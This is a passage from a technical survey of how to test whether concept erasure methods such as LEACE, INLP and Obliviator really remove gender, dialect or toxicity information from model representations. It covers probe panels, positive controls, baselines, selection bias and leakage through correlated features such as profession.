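In an extreme hypothetical case, a line is divided into 1,000 equal cells, with only men's vectors in the odd cells and only women's in the even ones, and the examples are spread evenly. At a coarse scale, the two groups look perfectly mixed. An MLP with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, the most common kind, computes a function with at most 129 straight pieces, so it can switch its answer at most 129 times. Even with ideal weights, its accuracy cannot exceed about 56.5%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest training example, reaches about 93% with 7,200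 training examples. An SVM with a large γ behaves similarly, because only nearby training vectors influence its answer.

For this reason, Akbari and colleagues attack each erased representation with ten classifiers and report the highest accuracy:

- three MLPs with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starting points;
- seven RBF-kernel SVMs, with γ between 0.5 and 10 and a penalty for training errors, C, between 1 and 10.

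Obliviator's results looked consistently worse under the original panel than under either an MLP with five hidden layers or random forests of 100 decision trees, which makes the panel the strongest test of the three. The panel's SVMs may well be the reason, since the deeper MLP did not make up for their absence.

Akbari and colleagues also use training accuracy as evidence. If a flexible classifier cannot fit even its training examples, the classes probably overlap. During Obliviator's erasure, the five-layer MLP's training and test accuracy both fell almost to chance. The researchers admit that this argument is limited because, with finitely many examples in a high-dimensional space, points rarely lie so close together that no classifier could separate them. The classifier therefore has to be flexible, but not so flexible that it can memorise any set of examples, and they give no rule for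 choosing how flexible it should be.

A network can also have low training accuracy because its training stalled, and they report that training difficulties had once kept their MLPs from detecting gender. Low training accuracy is therefore convincing evidence of erasure only if the same network can learn a pattern of similar difficulty from the same vectors. High training accuracy does not show whether the concept remains, since an SVM with a very large γ can memorise random labels.

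### What a nonlinear probe recovers after LEACE

Avitan and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of what LEACE leaves for nonlinear probes. They tested 13 language models, from 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from each model's middle layer. The concepts were gender in the biographies, the safety of a model's responses, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After LEACE, a new MLP probe scored on average 18 to 19 points above the majority baseline across the 39 combinations of model and concept, depending on how much damage to the control task they allow and whether scores below the baseline count as negative.

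The average probably understates the leakage for gender and safety, because Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods already solve the 13 sycophancy settings. If those settings contribute almost nothing to the average, the other 26 must average about 28 points.

Almost all of this leakage must be nonlinear, because the probes were trained on the same vectors used to fit LEACE, which leaves no linear signal in them. Part of it resembles the example of the narrow and wide classes. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the classes' covariances differed most, average leakage fell to about 9 points, so this simple correction to the variances removed roughly half of what LEACE had missed. The rest either needed a more complicated correction or lay in covariance differences outside those two directions.

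The leakage measured after LEACE is solid evidence that concept information survives, because a better probe could only have found more. The near-zero leakage reported for the full version of MANCE is weaker evidence that the information is gone. All the probes are two-layer MLPs with 128 hidden units, trained for 200 steps. The probe that guides MANCE's edits is also an MLP, so the erasure is tested with the same type of classifier that guided it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* shows that such a test can be badly misleading. Adding an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier would take little effort and would help check whether MANCE fails in the same way.

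### The strongest family depends on the dataset

Simai and colleagues compared probes in this way for their autoencoder. The strongest they found, an MLP with five hidden layers, is their main probe. They train it from three random starting points and keep the highest accuracy. They note that much earlier work used the standard MLP from the scikit-learn library, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units, and warn that a weaker probe underestimates leakage. They also tested the erased vectors with a four-layer MLP (three restarts), an RBF-kernel SVM (seven settings) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (two settings).

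| Dataset | Majority baseline | MLP | SVM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| DIAL-Mention, dialect | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| DIAL-Sentiment, dialect | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier is strongest on the biographies and on DIAL-Mention but weakest on DIAL-Sentiment, where the MLP is strongest. The differences on DIAL-Sentiment are small enough that they could be noise, but those on DIAL-Mention are harder to dismiss, since measured leakage is 2.8 points with the MLP and 7.2 with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Simai and colleagues say that their main conclusions do not depend on the choice of an MLP. That seems fair for the biographies, where all three families stay within about three points of the baseline. On DIAL-Mention, however, using the MLP alone would miss more than half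 of the leakage that another simple method found.

Switching to nearest neighbours everywhere would not be safe either. If the narrow and wide classes from the earlier example have 768 coordinates, the average squared distance per coordinate is 2 between two narrow vectors, 5 between a narrow and a wide one, and 8 between two wide ones. Even a wide vector's closest neighbours are therefore almost always narrow. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels every vector narrow and scores 50%, although the squared length of the vector separates the classes almost perfectly. The ranking is reversed for the line with 1,000 cells, so neither method can replace the other.

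### Building a panel of probes

These failures suggest some rules for anyone who wants a low score to mean something.

1. **Use families that fail in different ways.** A reasonable minimum is a linear probe, a probe that also receives squares or covariance features, MLPs of several sizes, an RBF-kernel SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. At least one should be unlike anything that the eraser used during its own training.
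2. **Train every probe from scratch on the finished representations.** The score of an adversary that trained with the eraser does not count.
3. **Fit the settings to the edited vectors.** Erasure can change their scale, so a value of γ that worked before may be useless afterwards. A sensible starting point is one divided by the median squared distance between vectors, with larger and smaller values around it.
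4. **Try the vectors at several dimensions.** Each probe should learn from the full vectors and from reduced versions, such as their leading principal components. A score above chance on the reduced vectors counts in full.
5. **Vary the amount of training data.** If accuracy is still rising when the training set doubles, the probe has not yet shown everything it could recover.
6. **Pick the winner on the tuning sample.** With 2,400 test examples and ten independent probes at chance, the highest test score would on average lie about 1.5 points above the baseline.

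Even a varied panel of probes can fail for reasons that nobody anticipated, so it needs a positive control, which is a signal that the tester plants in the edited vectors. The tester assigns each example a label by tossing a coin, changes the vectors slightly so that they carry this label, and trains the whole panel to predict it, with the same number of examples and the same search over settings as for the real concept. If the panel cannot find the planted label, its failure to find the real concept does not show that the concept is gone.

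The planted signal should resemble what an eraser might leave. Overwriting a few random directions in the space with new values is best, because the highest possible accuracy is then known exactly. Random directions are better than single coordinates, which a decision tree could check one at a time. The new values should also have the same average and overall variance as the values they replace, so that the signal does not stand out by its size.

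| Planted pattern | New values | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One direction, normal, with means one standard deviation apart | 69% |
| Difference in variances | Four directions, normal, with variance 1 or 4 before rescaling | 82% |
| Product of signs | Two directions with random signs, equal for one label and opposite for the other | 100% |
| Fine alternation | One direction cut into many cells, which alternate between the labels | 100% |

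The tester can weaken any of these patterns by planting the wrong label in some of the examples. Doing so in 40% of them lowers the maximum score for the last two patterns from 100% to 60%. The tester can repeat the test at several strengths to find the weakest signal that the panel still detects. If the panel detects a variance difference in four directions but misses one in only one direction, a baseline score for gender is good evidence against the larger difference but little evidence against the smaller one.

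The control has to use the edited vectors, not the originals, as the sigmoid kernel's 49% shows. The control would also have exposed the failure of Obliviator's MLPs if someone had planted a finely shuffled pattern and not just a shift in the means. A panel of probes can pass every control and still miss a pattern that none of the controls tested, and an adversary who knows how the eraser works may know better where to look.

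## Scores above chance without leftover concept information

Using a wider range of probes makes testers less likely to miss leakage, but it also makes a high score by luck more likely. A probe can also score above chance by identifying people whose labels were in its training data, and a tester can mistake a chance-level score for leakage by comparing it with the wrong baseline.

### Recognising people instead of gender

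Testing on new examples guards against memorisation only if the examples really are new. Suppose the vectors carry no general trace of gender, but the probe recognises a share f of the test examples because the same text, or nearly the same text, was in its training data. It gets those right and guesses the rest. With balanced classes,

accuracy = f + (1 − f)/2 = 50% + f/2.

If one test biography in ten has a copy in the training data, the probe scores 55%, which looks like modest leakage.

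Elazar and Goldberg discarded duplicate tweets, but a probe can still recognise an author from different tweets. Their age and gender data contained 170,000 tweets by 436 people, or about 390 each, so a random split puts nearly every author in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn that tweets about a certain football club come from one man, and recall his label.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on who will attack the vectors. A vector that identifies its author has mutual information with gender, which an adversary can use if they have gender labels for the same people, but not if they only have vectors from new people. A company that screens new applicants mostly needs to know what its vectors reveal about new people, so it should split its data by person.

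### The wrong baseline

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested three kinds of probe on GPT-2 after randomizing the language model's weights, which removed everything it had learned. One task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. All three probes scored 78.33%, exactly the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer. That is 28 points above the 50% expected from a coin toss, so using 50% as the baseline would wrongly suggest that the model had learned something about the task.

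Even the overall majority baseline can be too low. If the mix of labels changes along a sequence, a probe that detects only position will beat that baseline. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that accounts for position, which is 50.0%, 24.2% and 17.7% on its three tasks. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored within a quarter of a percentage point of this baseline on each task.

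### The best of ten useless probes

Suppose the erased vectors are independent of gender and ten probes guess on 2,400 balanced test examples. Each accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,400) ≈ 1.02 percentage points.

The largest of ten independent standard normal values is 1.54 on average, so the best of the ten probes should score about 51.6% on average. The probability that at least one probe passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 40%. The table shows how far above chance the best score is on average.

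| Independent useless probes | 300 test examples | 2,400 test examples | 100,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

In practice the bias is smaller, because probes trained on the same vectors make similar mistakes. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score's error has a shared part and an independent part. The shared part moves all the scores together and averages out to zero, so only the independent parts bias the highest score upward, and the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the bias for ten probes on 2,400 examples is 1.1 points.

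Choosing the probe on validation data and reporting its score on test data removes the bias from picking the best probe, because the test data play no part in the choice. The chosen probe's validation score is still too good. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models for every estimate, picked the one with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on the test set.

The same bias affects the choice of a layer to probe. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed every stage of six models of brain-wave recordings. Picking the stage by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the model's output only because of this choice. The 0.034 probably overstates the bias, since it also includes cases where the stage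 with the best validation score was a poor one. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison over twelve layers and found gaps of only 0.001 to 0.019.

Some researchers still use the test data to choose which result to report. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) acknowledges choosing the best direction in each layer on the same data used to report its score, and argues that this favours every layer alike. That defence is reasonable for comparing layers, but it doesn't work for erasure, where the question is whether a single score is above chance.

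### A leakage result that did not carry over

Elazar and Goldberg trained classifiers that recovered gender and age from an encoder whose adversarial training seemed to have removed them. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether those classifiers would also work on other people's writing.

They re-ran the original code on the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. They also set aside 10,000 test tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the trained classifiers, unchanged, to tweets from two other sources and to blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Chance is 50% throughout.

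| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Original collection, shuffled labels | 49.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Tweets from Crowdflower | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
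| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Social media posts | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The gender classifiers lost most of their lead over chance on other tweets, and so did the classifier trained on the encoder without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied on correlations specific to one sample. They distinguish these from prevalent correlations, such as the phrase "as a mother", which indicate gender almost everywhere. Because scores also fell without an adversary, the low scores on new data can't be credited to adversarial training, which had little transferable leakage to remove.

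In a further test, 28 people guessed whether a man or a woman had written tweets that the classifiers had labelled correctly with high confidence. They used a scale from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman). Tweets chosen without adversarial training averaged 4.7 if a man had written them and 5.7 if a woman had, and the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence, since a classifier can use patterns that people don't notice.

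The results for age are less clear. Barrett and colleagues had no second set of tweets with age labels, and on blogs the classifier for the adversarially trained encoder scored 55.1%, higher than on the original collection. The gender score of 52.6% on the 100 other authors is also hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues do not mark it as significant, although it would be more than eleven standard errors above chance if all 49,600 sentences were independent. Sentences by the same person are not independent, so the evidence is much weaker than that, though not clearly zero.

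The original collection has the same problem, because at about 390 tweets per person, its 10,000 test tweets come from about 26 people. Getting 80% of one person's tweets right would raise the overall score by more than a percentage point. This kind of luck might help explain the 67.9% for age, which is higher than the 64.8% that Elazar and Goldberg reached by training a network directly to predict age.

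Barrett and colleagues did not train new classifiers on the new data, which is a more basic limit. An old classifier can fail because the new vectors contain no gender information, or because gender correlates with different features in them. For example, the women in one sample may write more about work, and those in another more about sport. Barrett and colleagues say that the biases "would therefore not bias the decisions of the model on new samples", but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that these particular classifiers do not transfer.

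So the study undermines the idea that the measured gender leakage would also occur when the encoder is applied to new users. It does not show that the original vectors lacked gender information. On the original collection, the classifiers still scored above chance on authors they had never seen, so recognising authors cannot be the whole explanation. Barrett and colleagues did not re-test dialect leakage, and they describe their results as orthogonal to the main 2018 finding that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

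### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech such as noun or verb. Their control works as follows:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely.
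2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

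Hewitt and Liang scored both tasks on sentences that the probes had not seen. A probe can still predict random tags in those sentences because the words recur. The ceiling on its accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest, the same formula as for duplicate biographies. Testing on new sentences stops a probe from raising its score by memorising individual examples, but it can still raise its score by using whatever the examples share.

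A probe can't benefit from memorising words or tokens if none of those in the test set appear in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, splits its data this way and argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary. That seems right as far as memorisation is concerned, but such a split doesn't correct a wrong baseline or prevent one of many probes from scoring well by chance.

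For erasure, the equivalent control assigns each author a random gender label and uses the same label in the training and test sets. A probe that predicts these labels better than chance is recognising authors, so the tester should split the data differently. Subtracting the control score from the real one can understate the leakage. Suppose a probe predicts gender with 60% accuracy for authors it has never seen, and random labels with 58% accuracy for authors it was trained on. The leakage for unseen authors is ten points above chance, but subtraction would give only two.

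Later work raises other objections to selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag, and ask why a probe's ability to memorise should count against it. Li and colleagues found that the control score also depends on the representation. An MLP predicted random tags with 69.6% accuracy from GPT-2's vectors, but with only 45.7% after they reset the model's weights. An eraser could therefore change a probe's selectivity by making words or authors harder to recognise, without changing the information about gender. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that doesn't require tuning probes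 for selectivity.

Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a check on probes, and researchers have adapted them to other kinds of data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for vectors taken from different positions in a model's reasoning. One gives all the vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe that scores higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using something besides position.

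### Shuffled labels and new samples

Rerunning the whole test with shuffled labels shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find, but the result depends on how the tester shuffles them. Suppose again that the vectors carry no general trace of gender, but the probe recognises who wrote one in five test tweets when those authors also appear in its training data.

| Labels | Split | Expected accuracy |
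|---|---|---|
| Real | By tweet | 60% |
| Shuffled separately for each tweet | By tweet | 50% |
| One random label per author | By tweet | 60% |
| Real | By author | 50% |

Shuffling labels tweet by tweet gives 50%, which makes the 60% from the real labels look like proof of leakage. The problem shows up only if each author keeps one shuffled label across the training and test data. Shuffling only the training labels would also miss it, because an author's training label would no longer match their test label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only training labels, but it also keeps whole types of scenario out of training, so its probes have fewer familiar situations to recognise.

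The run with shuffled labels has to redo every choice made in the real run, including searching over settings and selecting the best probe. If the eraser was fitted on data the probes don't use, it can stay fixed. If it shares data with the probes, the tester should shuffle the labels before fitting it, so that the shuffled scores include any bias from the shared data.

Probes often score at chance on shuffled labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a task with three answers averaged 33.2% on shuffled labels across 13 language models. But the expected value isn't always obvious. Jeon and colleagues retrained a simple baseline for recognising eight emotions on shuffled labels 500 times per split. It averaged 0.117 to 0.118, a little below the nominal chance level of 0.125, because they used the F1 score averaged over classes instead of accuracy. *The Ignition Index* (2026)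 measures how abruptly probe accuracy rises, a quantity that should be near zero for shuffled labels. This quantity was exactly zero for six of the eleven models, but the average over all eleven was 11.8.

Shuffling cannot show whether leakage in one collection will appear in another. To find out, the tester needs a new sample of different people, and should test both the old probe and a new one trained on part of that sample. If only the new probe succeeds, the new vectors still contain information about gender, but the clues differ from those in the first sample. If both fail, the original leakage may have been specific to the first sample, provided the new probe was trained on enough people. The 100 additional Twitter authors would probably be too few, since a probe trained on 80 of them and tested on 20 could easily fit the habits of a few individuals instead of signs of gender.

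## Concept information carried by correlated features

Even a leakage score confirmed on new people, with fresh probes and the right baseline, can come entirely from a feature the eraser was meant to keep. In the biographies, that feature is profession, which predicts gender even when the vectors have no direct trace of gender. Profession is a proxy feature, meaning one that is correlated with the concept but is not the concept itself.

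### Overall leakage and leakage within a profession

Suppose a sample has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. Half the people are women, so the majority baseline is 50% and the entropy of gender is one bit. An eraser keeps the profession and deletes everything else. A probe that predicts "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 90% of the time. Knowing the profession leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about gender, so the erased vectors still carry 0.531 bits of information about it.

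All the nurses have identical vectors, so a probe can do no better than predict "woman" for every nurse. This is right 90% of the time, which is the majority baseline for nurses. The surgeons' vectors are also identical to one another, so a probe can't beat the majority baseline for surgeons either.

Marginal leakage, I(X′; Z), is zero when the vector X′ is independent of gender Z. Conditional leakage, I(X′; Z | Y), is zero when the vector is independent of gender among people with the same task label Y, here the profession. Either can be zero without the other. For example, suppose a vector records only whether someone's gender is the usual one for their profession, and this is true of 90% of the women and 90% of the men. Marginal leakage is then zero, but the vector and the profession together determine gender exactly.

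| What the vector contains | Marginal leakage | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Whether the gender is usual for the profession | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| Both | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |

The chain rule for mutual information connects the two quantities:

I(X′; Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(X′; Z | Y) − I(Y; Z | X′).

If the vector reveals the profession exactly, the last term is zero. Marginal leakage then cannot fall below I(Y; Z), the information that profession carries about gender, however good the eraser is.

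### What full independence costs

Accuracies obey a similar limit. Take any classifier that guesses the profession from the edited vectors, and read "nurse" as "woman" and "surgeon" as "man". The result is a gender classifier. It is right whenever the profession guess is right and the person has the usual gender for that profession, so

gender accuracy ≥ profession accuracy + agreement − 100%,

where agreement is the share of people with the usual gender, 90% in the example. If a probe still predicts profession with 80% accuracy, gender accuracy must be at least 70%. To bring gender down to 50%, the eraser has to push profession accuracy down to 60% or less.

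The inequality is also an easy check on the probes. If a gender probe scores below the relabelled profession probe, it has missed leakage that the profession probe detected.

Akbari and colleagues measured this loss for Obliviator on DIAL-Sentiment, using vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. In the 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. In the 50% split, half of each were. Obliviator did not use the sentiment labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of the erasure.

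| Accuracy in predicting dialect | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Lowering dialect accuracy to 55% reduces sentiment accuracy by less than one point when the two labels are unrelated and by almost 15 points in the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to biased sampling, which distorts the estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on dialect. That explanation is fair if the skew exists only in the sample. If the skew were real, even a perfect estimate would not have helped much, because sentiment would be evidence of dialect and full independence would require removing some sentiment information. The inequality doesn't show how much of the loss was unavoidable,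 because with 80% agreement between the labels in the test tweets, it allows up to 75% sentiment accuracy, which is more than the vectors gave before erasure.

Simai and colleagues simulated data from three hidden variables and a concept with four values, and made the concept increasingly correlated with the first variable. After erasure, a probe for the concept stayed near the 25% accuracy expected by chance at every correlation strength. The two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the first became gradually harder to recover as its correlation with the concept increased.

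The conflict is evidently milder with all 28 professions in the biographies than with only nurses and surgeons. On vectors from DeepSeek-7B, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 76% with gender accuracy at about 57%. Akbari and colleagues also lost little profession accuracy on these vectors when Obliviator could use the profession labels. They take this as a strong sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link. That may be right for much of the loss they saw with weaker models, but the inequality applies to every model.

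### A floor for toxicity

Simai and colleagues estimated how well a prompt's topic alone predicts its toxicity. They labelled prompts as toxic or non-toxic, balanced the two classes, and sorted the prompts into 20 topics by clustering their sentence embeddings. Topic predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. They say this limits how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content.

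The 71.4% figure is useful, but it isn't a strict bound. A probe on the unedited vectors identified the topic only 52% of the time, so an eraser could keep all the topic information in the vectors and still score below 71.4%. The clusters may also partly reflect toxicity itself. If the insulting prompts ended up in their own cluster, some of what counts here as topic is the toxicity that the eraser was supposed to remove.

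A score at the floor also doesn't show that only topic information is left. MiMiC edits the vectors so that the toxic and non-toxic groups have the same mean and covariance. After this edit, a new probe scored 71.3%, almost exactly the floor. When Simai and colleagues reversed the edit mathematically and trained another probe, it scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the original vectors. The edited vectors therefore still contained the toxicity information, and the match with the floor was a coincidence.

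### Probes that use the proxy when they don't need it

A probe trained to predict a concept such as gender can also use features of a correlated task, such as profession, even when the direct traces of gender are strong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that separate coordinates hold the concept and the task, and that a linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from its own coordinates. They also assume that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough without regularisation. Under these assumptions, the probe will still use the task coordinates if these also separate the concept's values among the examples nearest the boundary.

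An invented case with two coordinates shows why. The first coordinate holds gender and the second profession.

| Group | Original position | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeons | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurses | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |

The sign of the first coordinate gives everyone's gender with a margin of 1. The sign of the sum of both coordinates does too, with a margin of 1.41, so the probe uses the sum. INLP then deletes that direction, and the last column shows the result. Male surgeons and female nurses are now indistinguishable, so their profession is lost. Female surgeons and male nurses remain separate, and their position still reveals their gender. A profession classifier that reads only the second coordinate gave all surgeons the same value before the deletion, but now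 gives 2 for female surgeons and 0 for male surgeons.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this damage in real models. They trained classifiers on data with a single concept value, so the classifiers had no reason to use the concept, and then applied INLP. Correct removal should not have affected these classifiers. On MultiNLI, where the task is to recognise contradictions between sentences and the concept is the presence of negation words, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because the classifiers could already depend more on the concept by the time accuracy began to drop. At that stage in a synthetic task where the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of the examples, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about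 25 points, which was more than before INLP.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, which removes a concept with INLP and takes a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model used the concept. Here, accuracy dropped even though the classifier had never used it.

With adversarial training, the problem was instead that a tester couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the concept's own features were gone. The accuracy fell only to about the level of agreement between the task and concept labels. A clean representation that kept the task would give that accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that still contains the concept's own features can give it too.

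They propose looking at the people for whom the correlation fails, such as male nurses and female surgeons. A gender probe that relies on profession gets exactly these people wrong. Their spuriousness score for a probe f is

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f / Acc*|,

where Acc_f is its accuracy on these people and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean probe, trained on examples with a single task label. In the example with nurses and surgeons, a probe that uses only profession has Acc_f = 0 and so a score of 1.

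Kumar and colleagues' proof covers fixed encoders and linear probes, and their experiments test two removal methods. They conjecture that any eraser built on probes fails in a similar way. LEACE uses class means instead of a trained probe, but the difference between those means also includes the difference in profession.

### Probes inside each profession

To measure conditional leakage, a tester can fit a separate gender probe for each profession. Since 90% of the nurses are women, an ordinary probe could reach 90% accuracy on them by always predicting "woman". The tester therefore gives the two genders equal total weight in training and reports balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%. The tester has to calculate balanced accuracy within each profession before averaging. If the tester pools everyone first, a probe that predicts "woman" for every nurse and another that predicts "man" for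 every surgeon together score 90% without using the vectors.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, fitted probes of this kind to the nurses and surgeons in the biographies. The data are close to the invented example: 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women, and agreement is 88.5%. Pont and Garth reduced BERT's vectors to 128 dimensions and applied several erasers, set so that an ordinary linear gender probe scored below 10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect (a balanced accuracy below 55%). The two leakage columns use the same scale.

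| Eraser | Profession accuracy | Linear gender leakage within professions | Nonlinear gender leakage overall | Lowest possible gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.6 | 98.9 | 85% |
| INLP | 71.7% | 77.6 | 93.6 | 60% |
| LEACE | 76.6% | 95.1 | 98.1 | 65% |
| KRaM | 68.2% | 58.7 | 76.6 | 57% |
| Obliviator | 75.1% | 86.4 | 93.4 | 64% |
| Pont and Garth's method, then LEACE | 94.7% | 95.8 | 98.6 | 83% |

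After LEACE, one linear probe can recover almost no gender information, but two linear probes, one per profession, recover nearly all of it. The invented sample shows how this can happen. Let p be +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and let g be +1 for men and −1 for women. If the vector is (p, g), LEACE leaves only p − 0.8g, or a multiple of it, because no other linear combination is uncorrelated with gender.

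| Group | Share of the sample | Value of p − 0.8g |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 45% | 0.2 |
| Female nurses | 45% | −0.2 |
| Female surgeons | 5% | 1.8 |
| Male nurses | 5% | −1.8 |

After LEACE, the values for men and women both average zero, so logistic regression cannot predict gender from them. But among surgeons, every value above 1 belongs to a woman. LEACE has offset a small difference in the common groups with a large one in the rare groups, and gender is as easy to predict within each profession as it was before.

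The sign of this number also gives the profession, and therefore gender with 90% accuracy. This rule is linear, but a gender probe trained with cross-entropy won't find it. The last column of the results applies the earlier inequality to the real data. After Pont and Garth's method and LEACE, a linear probe predicts profession correctly 94.7% of the time. Its answers, read as gender, must therefore be right for at least 83% of people, even though the vectors passed the test for low linear leakage. Pont and Garth present their method as preserving more task information at the same linear leakage, and say it does not guarantee complete removal. That caveat matters here because much of the preserved task information can also be used to predict gender.

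Separate probes can detect more concept information than an ordinary probe even before erasure. Pont and Garth trained their probes for DIAL-Mention on tweets where the dialect and mention labels agreed 90% of the time, and tested them on tweets where the two were unrelated. On the original vectors, the ordinary linear probe scored 54.6 and the separate probes 61.8. The ordinary probe probably relied partly on signs of a mention, which did not help on the test tweets. A balanced test set removes the correlated feature's contribution to the score, but a probe trained on skewed data may then understate how much concept information remains.

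### Conditional usable information

Splitting the data by task label becomes impractical when there are many labels or when the proxy is itself a vector. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the proxy to the probe as an extra input. Let V be the chosen family of probes, and let H_V be the lowest average cross-entropy that this family can reach with given inputs. For a baseline B, such as profession, the conditional usable information is

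I_V(X′ → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, X′).

To estimate how many bits of information about the concept a vector adds beyond the profession, a tester trains one probe on the profession, with zeros in place of the vector, and another on the profession and the vector together. The estimate is the first probe's loss on test data minus the second's. In the example, the probe trained on the profession alone has a loss of 0.469 bits. A vector that contains only the profession cannot reduce this loss. The number that LEACE leaves reduces it to zero, because a linear probe can compute g from p and p − 0.8g.

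Testers often make a simpler comparison by scoring the vector and the baseline separately and subtracting. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalises a vector for lacking what the baseline already has. They compared the two methods on ELMo, measuring the part-of-speech information that each layer adds to the plain word vectors. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already contained.

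Their experiments use linear probes on the joined inputs, which can miss leakage that a separate probe for each profession would find. For example, when the flag marks a gender as unusual, a nurse is a man and a surgeon is a woman. A linear probe gives the flag the same weight for every profession, so it gains nothing from the flag. Adding the products of profession and vector as inputs solves this problem and is equivalent to fitting one probe per profession.

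A tester must also decide how many extra bits are too many. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used the same measure to check whether datasets are too easy. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the full text gave a small language model 0.649 bits about the label, and a list of offensive words alone gave 0.563. The difference of 0.086 bits counts as extra information if the threshold is 0.01 bits, but not if it is 0.1. For erasure, it would be better to set the threshold before seeing the result.

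### Choosing between marginal and conditional leakage

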